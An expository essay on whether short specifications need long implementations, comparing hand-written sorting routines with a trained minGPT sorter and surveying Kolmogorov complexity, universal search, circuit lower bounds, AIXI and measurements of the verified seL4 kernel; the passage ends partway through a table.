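# Whether simple specifications need complex implementations: conventional software and machine learning compared

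## What is being compared: specifications, implementations and their size

Software engineers and machine-learning researchers both start from a *specification*, which states what a system must achieve and leaves open how. An *implementation* is what does the task when it runs, whether source code, the trained numbers inside a neural network, or both. "Win at chess" is a short specification, but the programs that satisfy it are long. People in both fields ask how the size of a specification relates to the size of its implementation, and whether the answer changes when a training procedure finds the implementation instead of a person writing it. Philosophers of AI ask a related question about whether a simple goal can go with any level of intelligence.

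*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "specification" for the task of conveying to a machine-learning system what its designers want, and notes that the word has other uses. Here the word always means the statement.

### Sorting a list

Sorting makes a good worked example because people have stated it, written it by hand in short and long versions, and trained networks to do it. *Insertion Sort, Correctly* (2024), a blog post on proving programs correct, has the specification in one English sentence: the post asks for a list with the same elements as the input, in sorted order. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proof, puts this into logic. A function f is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list x,

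Permutation(x, f(x)) and sorted(f(x)).

The specification needs both conditions. If it required only that the output be sorted, a function that always returns the empty list would satisfy it. If it required only that the output be a permutation of the input, a function that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it.

The line is short partly because it uses two words that are defined elsewhere. The definition of "sorted" has three clauses: the empty list is sorted; a list of one item is sorted; and a longer list is sorted if its first item is no larger than its second and everything after the first item is sorted. Even sorting has no single specification, because "sorted" can also be defined by requiring each item to be no larger than every later item. The two definitions cover exactly the same lists, but the textbook rates the difficulty of the key step in the correctness proof at three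 stars with the first definition and five with the second.

The chapter's program takes ten lines and works by inserting items into a list that is already in order. It compares the new item with the first one in the list. If the new item is no larger, it goes in front; otherwise the program tries again with the rest of the list. To sort a list, the program sets the first item aside, sorts the others by the same method, and inserts the first item into the result. Given 3, 1, 2, it sorts 1, 2 and then inserts the 3 after both. On average each new item passes half of those already in place, so sorting N items in random order takes about N²/4 comparisons. Princeton's *Insertion Sort*, another version of the chapter, notes that other methods need time proportional only to N log N, but that the simple program can be faster on small inputs and is easier to write and to prove correct.

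Python's built-in sort is an example of a fast library routine. Peters (2002), in *Replaced samplesort with a stable, adaptive mergesort*, added 772 lines to one file and removed 406. A later port, RPython's *listsort.py*, has 680 lines, including comments. The method, which Tim Peters named timsort, goes through the list once, finds stretches that already ascend or descend, reverses the descending ones and merges each stretch into the earlier ones. According to the developers' notes in CPython, the standard version of Python, "Everything else is complication for speed, and some hard-won measure of memory efficiency."

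Timsort made 19,606,028 comparisons to sort 1,048,576 items in random order. No method that works by comparing items can average fewer than 19,458,756. Insertion sort would need about 275 billion, some fourteen thousand times as many as timsort. Avoiding N² growth does not require timsort's seven hundred lines, since a textbook mergesort achieves N log N in a couple of dozen. Much of timsort's code exploits order already present in the input. On the same number of items, in order except for three random swaps, timsort made 1,048,958 comparisons, while the routine it replaced made 19.8 million.

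The one-line condition sets no limit on time or memory, so the ten-line program meets it as fully as timsort does, and arguably more reliably. Peters's original rule for choosing which stretches to merge did not preserve the intended relations between their lengths. According to the CPython notes, researchers found the fault only when they tried to complete a computer-generated proof of correctness.

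The trained version comes from minGPT, a small teaching edition of the code behind GPT language models. Willison (2022), in *karpathy/minGPT*, describes it as a few hundred lines of code by Andrej Karpathy. One of its demonstrations trains a network to sort six digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The network has about 90,000 *parameters* (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. It made no errors in 5,000 tests on lists from the training set and 5,000 on lists that Karpathy had held back. Only 729 such lists exist, so both sets of tests include many repeats.

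### How training produces a sorter

The network is a long formula with a fixed shape, called its *architecture*. The formula takes in digits as rows of numbers, multiplies and adds them together with the parameters, and outputs three probabilities, one for each digit that could come next in the sorted list. To sort, the program runs the formula six times and appends the most likely digit each time. The architecture here is a transformer, the design behind current language models, in which "attention" steps let each position use numbers from earlier positions.

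At the start the parameters are random and the output is close to guesswork. Training then repeats one step, two thousand times in this demonstration. The procedure draws a batch of lists, runs the network on them and computes the *training objective*, the number that it pushes up or down. In this case the objective is prediction error, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right digit. Blind guessing among three digits would score ln 3, about 1.10, and Karpathy's recorded run began at 1.06. Calculus then supplies the gradient: for each parameter, how fast the error would change if that parameter alone moved a little. Every parameter shifts slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version of the rule,

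θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ,

where θ is a parameter, L the error and η a small step size. By step 1,900 the error had fallen to 0.0004, which corresponds to a probability above 99.9 per cent on the right digit. At no point did anyone write an insertion or a merge.

The objective can also be a reward. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting* (2025), the researchers rewarded a small transformer for eventually putting a sequence in order, so even an inefficient way of sorting could receive the full reward. This reward is close to the textbook's one-line condition, expressed as a number.

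### Where the specification of a trained system sits

The one-line condition appears nowhere in the minGPT demonstration. The objective, the data and the architecture define the task instead. The objective counts errors only at the output positions. The correct answers in the data come from a library sorting function, which is itself an existing implementation. Karpathy also meant to train the network on extra lists with many repeated digits, because it seemed to struggle with those, so he wrote a filter that half the time discards any list with more than three distinct digits. The lists use only three digits, so the filter never removes anything and has no effect on what the network learns. The architecture has room for eleven positions, six for the input and five for output fed back in, so a list of seven digits does not fit.

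These choices also shape how the network sorts. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer networks on lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50 and varied the typical gap between neighbours in the sorted list. With an average gap of about 4.7, the network's two attention heads (units that do the attention step in parallel) divided the range of numbers between them. With a gap of about 2.2, one head ended up copying numbers forward and the other damping the copying, even though both sets of lists are good examples of sorting.

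Fixing the objective, data and architecture still does not fully determine what a network learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) varied only the random starting values of the parameters. The networks sorted lists of the training length, 16 numbers, with a measured accuracy of 100 per cent, but they used two different internal methods. Only one method also worked on longer lists, and in one batch of 100 starting points, 26 per cent of the networks learned it. The others also failed on runs of consecutive integers, which random sampling at the training length almost never produces. The designers' set-up therefore did not fully specify sorting, and chance determined whether a network could handle longer lists or these runs.

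A programmer's specification can sit in one document, as it does for the ten-line program, where a proof that the code meets the textbook's condition covers every possible list. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, considers this one of the real differences between the two kinds of program. One can prove, perhaps very laboriously, that an ordinary program matches its specification. One can also check that a deep network propagates its weights correctly, but proving anything about what it does is much harder. Most working software falls well short of the textbook case. Timsort, for example, grew large to meet demands about speed and memory, which Peters recorded in notes and benchmark tables.

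### Design and search

*Search versus design*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, also uses sorting to contrast design with search. In the essay's account, design alternates between construction, which adds working parts, and factorization, which rearranges those parts into pieces that each have a simple and accurate description. The insertion step in the ten-line program is such a piece, because you can use it knowing only that it puts an item in its place in an ordered list. Search alternates between construction and evaluation, repeatedly making a small change to the artifact and measuring the objective. Nothing in that loop favours pieces that a person could describe. The essay concludes that search will by default return unwieldy artifacts, since most possible artifacts are unwieldy.

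This argument is about proportions and has no measurements behind it, and small networks are a mild counterexample. In the experiments by Urdshals and Urdshals, the heads divided the work neatly after the network could already sort. This division lowered their measure of the network's complexity, even when they removed the usual pressure towards small weights. The essay is also about comprehensibility, which is different from size. Its example is that people reason easily about complicated social situations but struggle with abstract algebra, whose concepts are short to write down.

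### Four measures of size

Lines of code are a measure of how much people write and read, and the parameter count is the number of adjustable values in a network. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language, and it applies to both programs and weights. Running time is the amount of work a program or network does when it runs, which can be measured here by counting comparisons.

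| Implementation | Lines of code | Parameters | Bits as stored | Comparisons, 1,048,576 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 10 | 0 | about 2,000 | about 275 billion |
| Timsort | about 680 | 0 | roughly 200,000 | 19.6 million |
| minGPT sorter | about 300 | about 90,000 | about 3 million | cannot take the list |

The bit figures are rough estimates that assume 8 bits per character, 35 characters per line for timsort, and 32 bits per parameter. The figure of 300 lines comes from an early minGPT README and covers the whole implementation. The network has less than half as many lines of code as timsort but is about fifteen times as large in bits, and it handles only 729 lists, while timsort handles any list.

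Ranking the implementations by running time gives yet another order, which depends on the input. To sort six digits, insertion sort needs at most 15 comparisons, while the network performs at least roughly half a million multiplications. The standard library of the programming language Rust uses insertion sort for lists of up to 20 items. Its developers know of methods that are faster when a program sorts small lists repeatedly, but for general use they prefer insertion sort's smaller machine code, because larger code displaces the surrounding program from the processor's cache. They also found that over 90 per cent of the Rust compiler's own calls to the sorting routine involved lists of zero or one items.

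Description length depends on the language used. In Python, sorting takes only `sorted(x)`, because the seven hundred lines that implement it are already part of the language. The size of a stored file is also only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of its contents. Karpathy's notebook fixes its random seed, so on identical hardware and libraries the notebook and the network code, together perhaps 200,000 bits, should regenerate the three million bits of weights. That code includes a call to a hand-written sort. The limiting case is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, with no limit on running time.

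### Three questions that run together

Whether a short specification allows a short implementation depends on which programs exist, not on how anyone would find them. Sorting has a short specification and, if running time is ignored, a short implementation.

The table above should not be used to decide whether training, as a method of finding implementations, yields larger ones than programming does. Karpathy chose the network's size before training began, and training adjusted the parameters but not their number. Gatmiry and colleagues gave their networks two attention layers for a task that one layer can do, and removing the second layer from many of them did not reduce accuracy at the training length. A parameter count may therefore reflect the designer's choice more than what the task needs. Comparing sizes also means little unless performance is equal. *tas list sorting*, a hobbyist's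 network for inputs of up to 127 tokens (numbers and commas), sorts about 90 per cent of its lists correctly after a day of training, which no programmer would accept from ten lines of code.

Whether we can infer anything about a system's capability from the simplicity of its goal is a question about agents. Capability here means how well a system achieves goals, whatever they are, over a range of situations. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and the orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Sorting algorithms are little help in answering the question. Insertion sort and timsort share a one-line specification and differ fourteen-thousand-fold in speed on a long random list, but neither has goals in the relevant sense, and a faster sorter is better only at sorting.

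## What mathematics proves about short specifications and short programs

If running time is unlimited, any specification that a short program can check also has a short implementation. This may not hold when the running time, the programming language or the form of the implementation is restricted. For some specifications, mathematicians have proved how large the implementation must be under such restrictions, but they have proved very little about ordinary tasks with ordinary time limits.

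### Kolmogorov complexity

For a string of bits x, the formal definition of Kolmogorov complexity is

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed programming language and U(p) is what program p prints before it stops. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because an interpreter for one language can be written in the other. The first million digits of π have low complexity, since a few lines of code print them. Most strings have no such description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

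No program can compute K for every string. If one did, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program would be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. For a particular object, such as a file of trained weights, anyone can prove an upper bound on K by giving a short program that prints it, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists.

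### What a checker is worth

Suppose that a program V checks answers. Given an input x and a proposed answer y, V always stops and returns yes or no. A search program then needs three steps:

1. List all possible answers in order of length.
2. Run V(x, y) on each one.
3. Print the first y that V accepts, and stop.

If an acceptable answer exists, the loop reaches it after finitely many steps. The loop is the same for every task and only V changes, so

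length of the shortest implementation ≤ length(V) + c,

where c is the length of the loop, perhaps a few hundred bits. For sorting, V tests the textbook's two conditions, and the search program sorts every list correctly without containing any idea about how to sort. It is also useless. Even if it tries only rearrangements of its input, a list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Chess is similar. Under rules that end every game, a short program that follows every line of play to its end plays perfectly, but Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are some 10¹²⁰ possible games.

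The argument fails where no checker exists. "Given a program and its input, say whether the program ever stops" is a short specification, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can implement it. Suppose a program H did. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when run on its own text. D loops forever if p would stop, and stops otherwise. D would then stop on its own text exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

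A smaller version of this task, deciding which programs of at most n bits stop when given no input, has an implementation that is provably long. The task can be stated in one sentence plus the number n, and some implementation exists because the answers form a finite table. Given an implementation of m bits, a slightly longer program could use it to find the programs that stop, run them all, and print the first string that none of them printed. That string has complexity above n, so m must be at least n, less a term of the order of log n. About n bits are also enough, because an implementation can store the number of programs that stop, run all the programs in parallel, and wait until that many have stopped, at which point the rest never will. For n of a million, a one-sentence specification therefore needs an implementation of about a million bits, even with unlimited running time.

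### Universal search and its constants

In 1973 Leonid Levin found a better search, which fits on about a page and tries programs instead of answers. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of ℓ bits a share 2^−ℓ of the computing steps, and checks their outputs. If some program of ℓ bits finds and checks the answer in t steps, Levin's search finds an answer in about 2^ℓ · t steps. For a given program the factor 2^ℓ is the same for every input, so the search is within a constant factor of the fastest program for any task with checkable answers.

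For tasks with checkable answers, a time limit stated only as a rate of growth, such as "polynomial in the length of the input", therefore never requires a long implementation. If a huge program meets the limit, so does Levin's short one. However, the constant factor in Levin's running time can be enormous. The textbook's insertion sort takes about 2,000 bits, so the factor for finding it is 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰². A computer a billion times faster would reduce that to about 10⁵⁹³.

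Marcus Hutter reduced the factor to 5 in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His algorithm starts from any program for the task, however slow, and searches through proofs. Part of it lists all proofs in a formal system and collects each program that provably computes the same function within a provable time bound. Another part works out those bounds for the input at hand and selects the program with the lowest. Most of the computing time goes to running the selected program. If t(x) is the time bound of some such program on input x, and s(x) the time needed to compute that bound, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

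5 · t(x) + d · s(x) + c

steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) also sets out this bound, and notes that c and d depend on the program found and not on the input. They are enormous. The constant d grows as 2 to the power of the length of the program and its time bound, and c as 2 to the power of the length of the proof. A proof of 10,000 bits would be about a page of text, and it would already put c above 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps.

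Hutter also showed that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest programs that provably compute it. Using the shortest such program as the starting point of his algorithm produces a program that is longer by only a fixed number of bits and, ignoring constants, runs within a factor of 5 of the time of any provably correct program. His restriction to provable time bounds is necessary because Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm, only an endless series of faster and larger ones.

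If constants are ignored, a program can be both short and fast, but every practical comparison between insertion sort and timsort is about the constants.

### Factoring, with numbers

Factoring shows how much running time extra code can save. The specification is to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is N, and one multiplication checks an answer. Trial division takes three lines of code: start at 2, go up by one until a number divides N, and print that number.

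RSA-250 is a 250-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. Its smaller prime factor is about 3.3 × 10¹²⁴, so trial division would need about that many divisions. At a trillion divisions a second, this would take roughly 10¹¹² seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Pollard's rho method, which fits in a dozen lines, needs about 10⁶² steps, roughly the square root of the factor. Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250 with the number field sieve in February 2020, a record at the time. This took about 2,700 core-years, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ clock cycles. Their software, CADO-NFS, has at least tens of thousands of lines of code.

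Factoring 1649 shows the idea behind the sieve on a small scale. We square the numbers just above its square root and keep the remainders on division by 1649. The square of 41 leaves 32 and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6400, which is 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, 1649 must divide 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97. For large N, the hard parts are finding remainders that split into small primes and choosing which of them to multiply. Most of the sieve's code does these two jobs, using methods from algebraic number theory to keep the numbers small and solving a system of millions of equations to choose the remainders.

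Trial division factors 1649 in 16 divisions, so the sieve is unnecessary there. Nobody has proved that factoring RSA-250 needs the longer program. No known theorem rules out a fast factoring method of twenty lines, and Levin's search already matches the running time of the number field sieve up to a constant factor. If a compact version of the sieve had 10,000 lines of 280 bits each, that constant would have more than 800,000 digits.

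By contrast, an elaborate new method for 3-SAT has so far saved no time on any input of a realistic size. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of rules about n switches, each mentioning at most three, and the task is to decide whether some setting obeys every rule. A few lines of code can try all 2ⁿ settings, about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted it. Enter.co reported in *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* that OpenAI had checked the proof by computer in the Lean language, and that a group led by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams would examine it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) credits a second algorithm to Anthropic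 and treats the hypothesis as refuted. The new running time is 2^(c · n log log n / √(log n)) for some constant c.

Large constants again limit what the proofs guarantee at practical sizes. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026), Dias and Lima assumed the proof was correct and calculated its constants for formulas with a bounded number of rules per switch. The guaranteed running time beats trying every setting only when the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), Majdoddin lowered the size at which that algorithm's guarantee beats the best older methods from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules to about 2⁴²⁰, in the favourable case of one rule per switch. Even 2⁴²⁰ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. These figures describe only what the proofs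 guarantee, so a better analysis could lower them further.

### Stored work and restricted languages

In 1988, Charles Bennett proposed a measure for objects that are short to describe but slow to produce. The *logical depth* of x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program, for some small s. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program just contains the string and prints it. Deep objects have short descriptions, but every near-shortest description takes a long time to run. Bennett also proved that a fast process cannot easily turn a shallow object into a deep one.

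minGPT's training code is much shorter than the sorter's weights, and rerunning it should regenerate them. If no description of the weights is much shorter than that code, their depth is at most the time the training run took. Part of a trained network's size can therefore be stored computation rather than information the task requires. A programmer also stores computation when saving a table of results to avoid recomputing them.

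Restricting the language can also make programs longer, and Blum proved in 1967 that it can do so without limit. In some restricted languages every program stops, for instance because each loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts. For any such language and any computable function g, however fast it grows, some function has a program of s bits in an ordinary language, but its shortest program in the restricted language has more than g(s) bits.

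The proof builds such a function using an ordinary program that contains its own length, s, which a standard construction makes possible. The program lists every restricted program of up to g(s) bits. On input j, it runs the j-th program in the list on j and returns the result plus one. On inputs beyond the end of the list, it returns 0. It always stops because restricted programs always stop. Its output differs from that of the j-th listed program on input j, so no restricted program of g(s) bits or fewer computes the same function. But the function is non-zero on only finitely many inputs, so a longer restricted program can compute it with a table.

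The function exists only to make the proof work, and the theorem does not imply that sorting or translation has the same problem. But it gives a reason not to treat a large implementation as evidence of a complex task when the form of the implementation was restricted in advance. A network that performs a fixed number of steps for each output is restricted in this way.

### Circuits

A Boolean circuit resembles a neural network more closely than a program does. It consists of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, and its size is the number of gates. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length and performs the same operations on every input, much as the minGPT sorter does with its six digits. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) note in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* that every polynomial-time algorithm has circuits of polynomial size, with very small overhead.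 Fast programs therefore give reasonably small circuits, so if a task has a short program but no small circuit, the program must be slow.

Shannon used only a counting argument to show in 1949 that almost all functions need huge circuits. A function from 20 input bits to one output bit is a table of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 answers, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. In a circuit with 20,000 gates, each gate computes one of 16 operations on two signals, and each signal comes from one of at most 20,020 places. Describing a gate therefore takes fewer than 33 bits, and describing the whole circuit takes about 652,000. This means there are at most about 2^652,000 such circuits, so they compute only a tiny fraction of the functions. Almost every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, as *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) recounts, and Oleg Lupanov proved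 in 1958 that about this many always suffice.

Counting also proves that some short specifications need enormous circuits. One is "the first function of 20 bits that no circuit of up to 20,000 gates computes", with functions ordered by their tables of answers. The counting argument guarantees that this function exists, and by definition its circuits have more than 20,000 gates. A short program can find it by going through the tables in order and testing each against every circuit of up to 20,000 gates, but this would take absurdly long. Changing 20 to 1,000 and raising the gate limit to match barely lengthens the specification, but the circuit then needs more than 10²⁹⁷ gates. A short specification can therefore require an implementation exponentially larger than itself if the implementation's form and number of steps are fixed.

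This function has no practical use, and finding it takes far longer than exponential time. *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size* (Chen, Hirahara and Ren, 2024) proves that circuits of nearly the maximum size are necessary for some problem that is somewhat closer to ordinary ones. A checker can settle that problem in exponential time when given evidence from two opposing sides.

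Much less has been proved about specifications that are quick to check. In 2022, Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved that a certain function computable in polynomial time needs at least about 3.1n gates, where n is the number of input bits. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026), in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*, still called this the state of the art in April. Later that year Mishra and Santhanam reported a bound of 3.5n, which they raised to about 4n in a revision of 3 November, cited by Yianni and Allahyar (2026) in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*. A bound of 4n means that at least roughly 4,000 gates are needed for 1,000 input bits. Many researchers expect 3-SAT to need circuits larger than any polynomial, but the bound Yianni and Allahyar proved is about 2.4 gates per input bit, under one way of writing formulas as bits. The elementary bound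 for that encoding was one gate per bit.

These proofs rely on gate elimination. Setting one input of a circuit to 0 or 1 simplifies and removes the gates it feeds. If some setting always removes at least three gates, repeating the step for nearly every input shows that a circuit with n inputs had at least about 3n gates. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension*, the arguments behind the bounds just above 3n cannot reach even 5n. The known bounds are little better for problems far too hard to solve in practice. Chukhin and colleagues report that for problems solvable in exponential time with free answers to NP questions, no bound above a constant times n existed until OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm implied one. They report that this bound exceeds linear size only by a factor of √(log n).

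The number of gates a simple task needs depends on what each gate can compute, and stronger bounds are known for more restricted circuits. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) contrasts the linear bounds for general circuits with exponential ones for circuits that have a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates. The standard example is parity, the task of saying whether an odd number of inputs are 1. A chain of n − 1 exclusive-or gates computes it, but a circuit with a fixed number of AND and OR layers needs exponentially many gates. The units of a neural network are more powerful than AND and OR gates because they add up their inputs. If unit k outputs 1 when at least k inputs are 1, then adding the outputs of units 1 to n with alternating signs gives the parity.

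### Predictors and AIXI

Shane Legg asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) whether a very general learner can be simple. A predictor in his sense is a program that reads the start of a sequence of bits and guesses the next one. It learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more:

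1. Take any predictor p, and build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p guesses from the bits before it.
2. The predictor is wrong about every bit of this sequence, so it does not learn it.
3. A program that prints the sequence needs only p and a fixed loop, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c.
4. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n. Hence K(p) > n − c.

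About n bits are also enough, by the same counting method used for the halting table. The predictor stores how many programs of up to n bits print endless sequences, runs them all until that many have printed past the current position, and predicts using one whose output matches the data so far. Legg also showed that in any consistent formal system, for large enough n, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence printed by a program of up to n bits. Otherwise a short program could search for such a proof and print the predictor, which would make the predictor too simple to learn all those sequences.

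AIXI, Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, looks like a counterexample because it fits on one line. At step k, with m the last step, AIXI chooses the action

a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ_{o_k r_k} … max over a_m of Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^(−length(q)).

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and q runs over all programs that would produce those observations and rewards in response to those actions. AIXI treats every program as a possible environment, gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is not computable, because it would have to determine which programs ever produce the required output, so this short specification has no exact implementation. The definition does not conflict with Legg's theorem, which is about predictors that can run.

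Hutter also gave a computable version, which considers only policies of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It needs about t · 2^l steps per decision, and for policies as long as the text of insertion sort, the factor 2^l is again about 10⁶⁰². The program is nevertheless short. Legg's theorem requires a complex predictor only if the predictor must learn simple sequences that take arbitrarily long to compute. If it must learn only those sequences that some program of up to n bits prints within a stated time limit, it can run all such programs up to the limit and follow the first one that fits the data. Apart from the limit, its description has to specify only n, which takes about log n bits, so the predictor is short, but running all those programs takes a long time. Legg's contrary sequence still exists, but computing it takes longer than the limit, so the predictor does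 not have to learn it.

### What a learner with limited time must store

Everyday learners have to economise on both. Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, defined a measure for them. Fix a time limit, and consider all models that can assign probabilities to some data within it. Choose the model that minimises

length of the model + expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help.

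The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of that best model. The remaining term is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to anyone working within the time limit.

A pseudorandom generator shows how this measure differs from Kolmogorov complexity. From a short seed it can produce a billion bits, whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most that of the generator and the seed together. A learner that cannot recover the seed in the time available finds no pattern to use, so its best model is a tiny one that treats every bit as a coin flip. The epiplexity is therefore close to zero, and the time-bounded entropy is close to a billion bits.

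Simple rules can also generate data from which a learner with limited computing power can learn a great deal. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and its rules fit in two lines. With enough time to compute, the best model of the game is those rules. A learner that must predict the grid a thousand steps ahead, without time to compute the steps in between, may do better with a catalogue of the patterns that persist, move and collide, which is much longer than the rules. The same applies to game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, whose training data came from the rules of the game and the program's own play. Classical theory holds that a fixed computation cannot add information to data, beyond the few bits that describe the computation. Finzi and colleagues point out that this assumes an observer with unlimited computing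 power, and that computation can increase the amount of structure a limited observer has to learn.

Epiplexity comes closest of the theories in this section to explaining why a trained network might need to be larger than the rules behind its task. Finzi and colleagues also give procedures for estimating it, and report that the estimates differ between sources of data and track performance on later tasks. These estimates depend on the models and training methods tried, so they do not prove how small a model can be.

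### Simple purposes and complex behaviour

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram argued more broadly that a system with a simple purpose need not look simple. In his account, engineers traditionally build from elements whose behaviour a simple formula predicts, so they come to expect simple behaviour wherever the purpose is simple. His counterexamples include simple local constraints on the cells of a grid that only fairly complex patterns can satisfy. He expected optimisation to lead advanced technology almost inevitably to increasingly complex behaviour, even for comparatively simple purposes.

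The examples support the claim that this can happen, but they do not show how often it does for purposes that people have. Wolfram believes the forecast about technology but has not established it. He is also describing complexity of behaviour. Many of the systems he studied have rules of only a few bits but produce intricate patterns when they run. In the terms used here, they have short implementations and complicated runs, as does the exhaustive chess program.

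### What remains to be measured

For a practical task, it would be useful to know the size of the smallest implementation that is accurate and fast enough on the inputs that occur. No theorem gives that size for chess, translation or even sorting in Python. Nobody knows whether the 680 lines of timsort, Python's sorting routine, could be cut to 300 without making it slower.

Exact answers exist only for very small cases. A sorting network is a circuit built from comparators, each of which puts two items in order. Jannis Harder proved by computer in 2020 that 11 items need 35 comparators and 12 items need 39. For larger lists, nearly all working software and all trained networks, the evidence consists of implementations that people have found, each of which shows that a certain size is enough. Researchers can test whether a smaller implementation would work by removing parts or training smaller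 versions, but so far they cannot prove that none would.

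## Measurements of conventional software, written by people and by AI

Very little software has a specification precise enough to count in lines, so researchers can rarely compare a program's size with the size of its specification. The best-studied exception is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware and passes messages between programs. Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, wrote seL4 together with a machine-checked proof that its C code meets a formal specification. The group counted 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the original kernel.

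### The seL4 kernel, call by call

Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe two specifications of the kernel in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. The abstract specification covers everything a user can observe, including what happens when errors occur. The executable specification sets out the low-level design, and a tool derived it from a working prototype written in Haskell. The group proved that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract one does.

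Other programs use the kernel by making calls to it, for instance to send a message. For each call, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013), in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, counted the lines of the specifications and of the C code that the call uses. They also counted *function points*, which measure software size based on what users require the software to do. They used the COSMIC version, which counts movements of data into and out of a function, and between the function and storage. seL4 has no user requirements document, so they counted function points from the user manual.

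Klein and colleagues give the resulting correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| | Abstract specification | Executable specification | C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function points | 0.31 (p = 0.09) | 0.15 (p = 0.42) | 0.19 (p = 0.32) |
| Abstract specification | | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Executable specification | | | 0.95 |

Calls with longer specifications have longer C code, and the relation is close to linear. Function points predict code length poorly. Their p-value of 0.32 means that if there were no relation, about one sample in three would show a correlation at least this strong by chance. But the p-values imply a sample of only about thirty calls, so the data are also compatible with a true correlation of 0.5 between function points and code length.

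This suggests that a task can look simple from outside and still need long code. The manual may describe a call briefly, but the length of an exact description of what the call must do in every case is a good guide to the length of the code.

Another reason for the match is that the executable specification is in effect a second implementation, so the correlation of 0.95 largely compares two similar programs. *Mind the Gap*, by Winwood, Klein and colleagues, prints the executable specification and the C code of one kernel function side by side. The function moves an access right from one table entry to another. In both versions the first six lines fill the new entry and clear the old one, and the rest repairs the links from neighbouring entries. The specification checks for a null pointer at every update, while the C code omits the check where the pointer cannot be null. The paper calls the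 similarity "not accidental", since the executable specification describes the low-level design in great detail, and says that most kernel functions show it.

The figure of 0.92 for the abstract specification is more informative, but the group wrote that specification after the executable one, when it already knew the design. Many calls probably share routines. If so, the same lines of specification and code count towards several calls, and the thirty data points are not independent. All the data come from one kernel, and the group that built it also measured it, as the list of studies in Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* shows. Staples and colleagues acknowledge that their finding about function points and code rests on one system, though they consider it largely consistent with earlier work.

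### Other verified systems

Gernot Heiser, who has long led the group, collected figures for six verified systems in his 2025 blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. The last column below is calculated from his figures.

| System | Specification (thousand lines) | Code (thousand lines) | Proof (thousand lines) | Lines of specification per 100 lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
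| seL4 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 165 | 58 |
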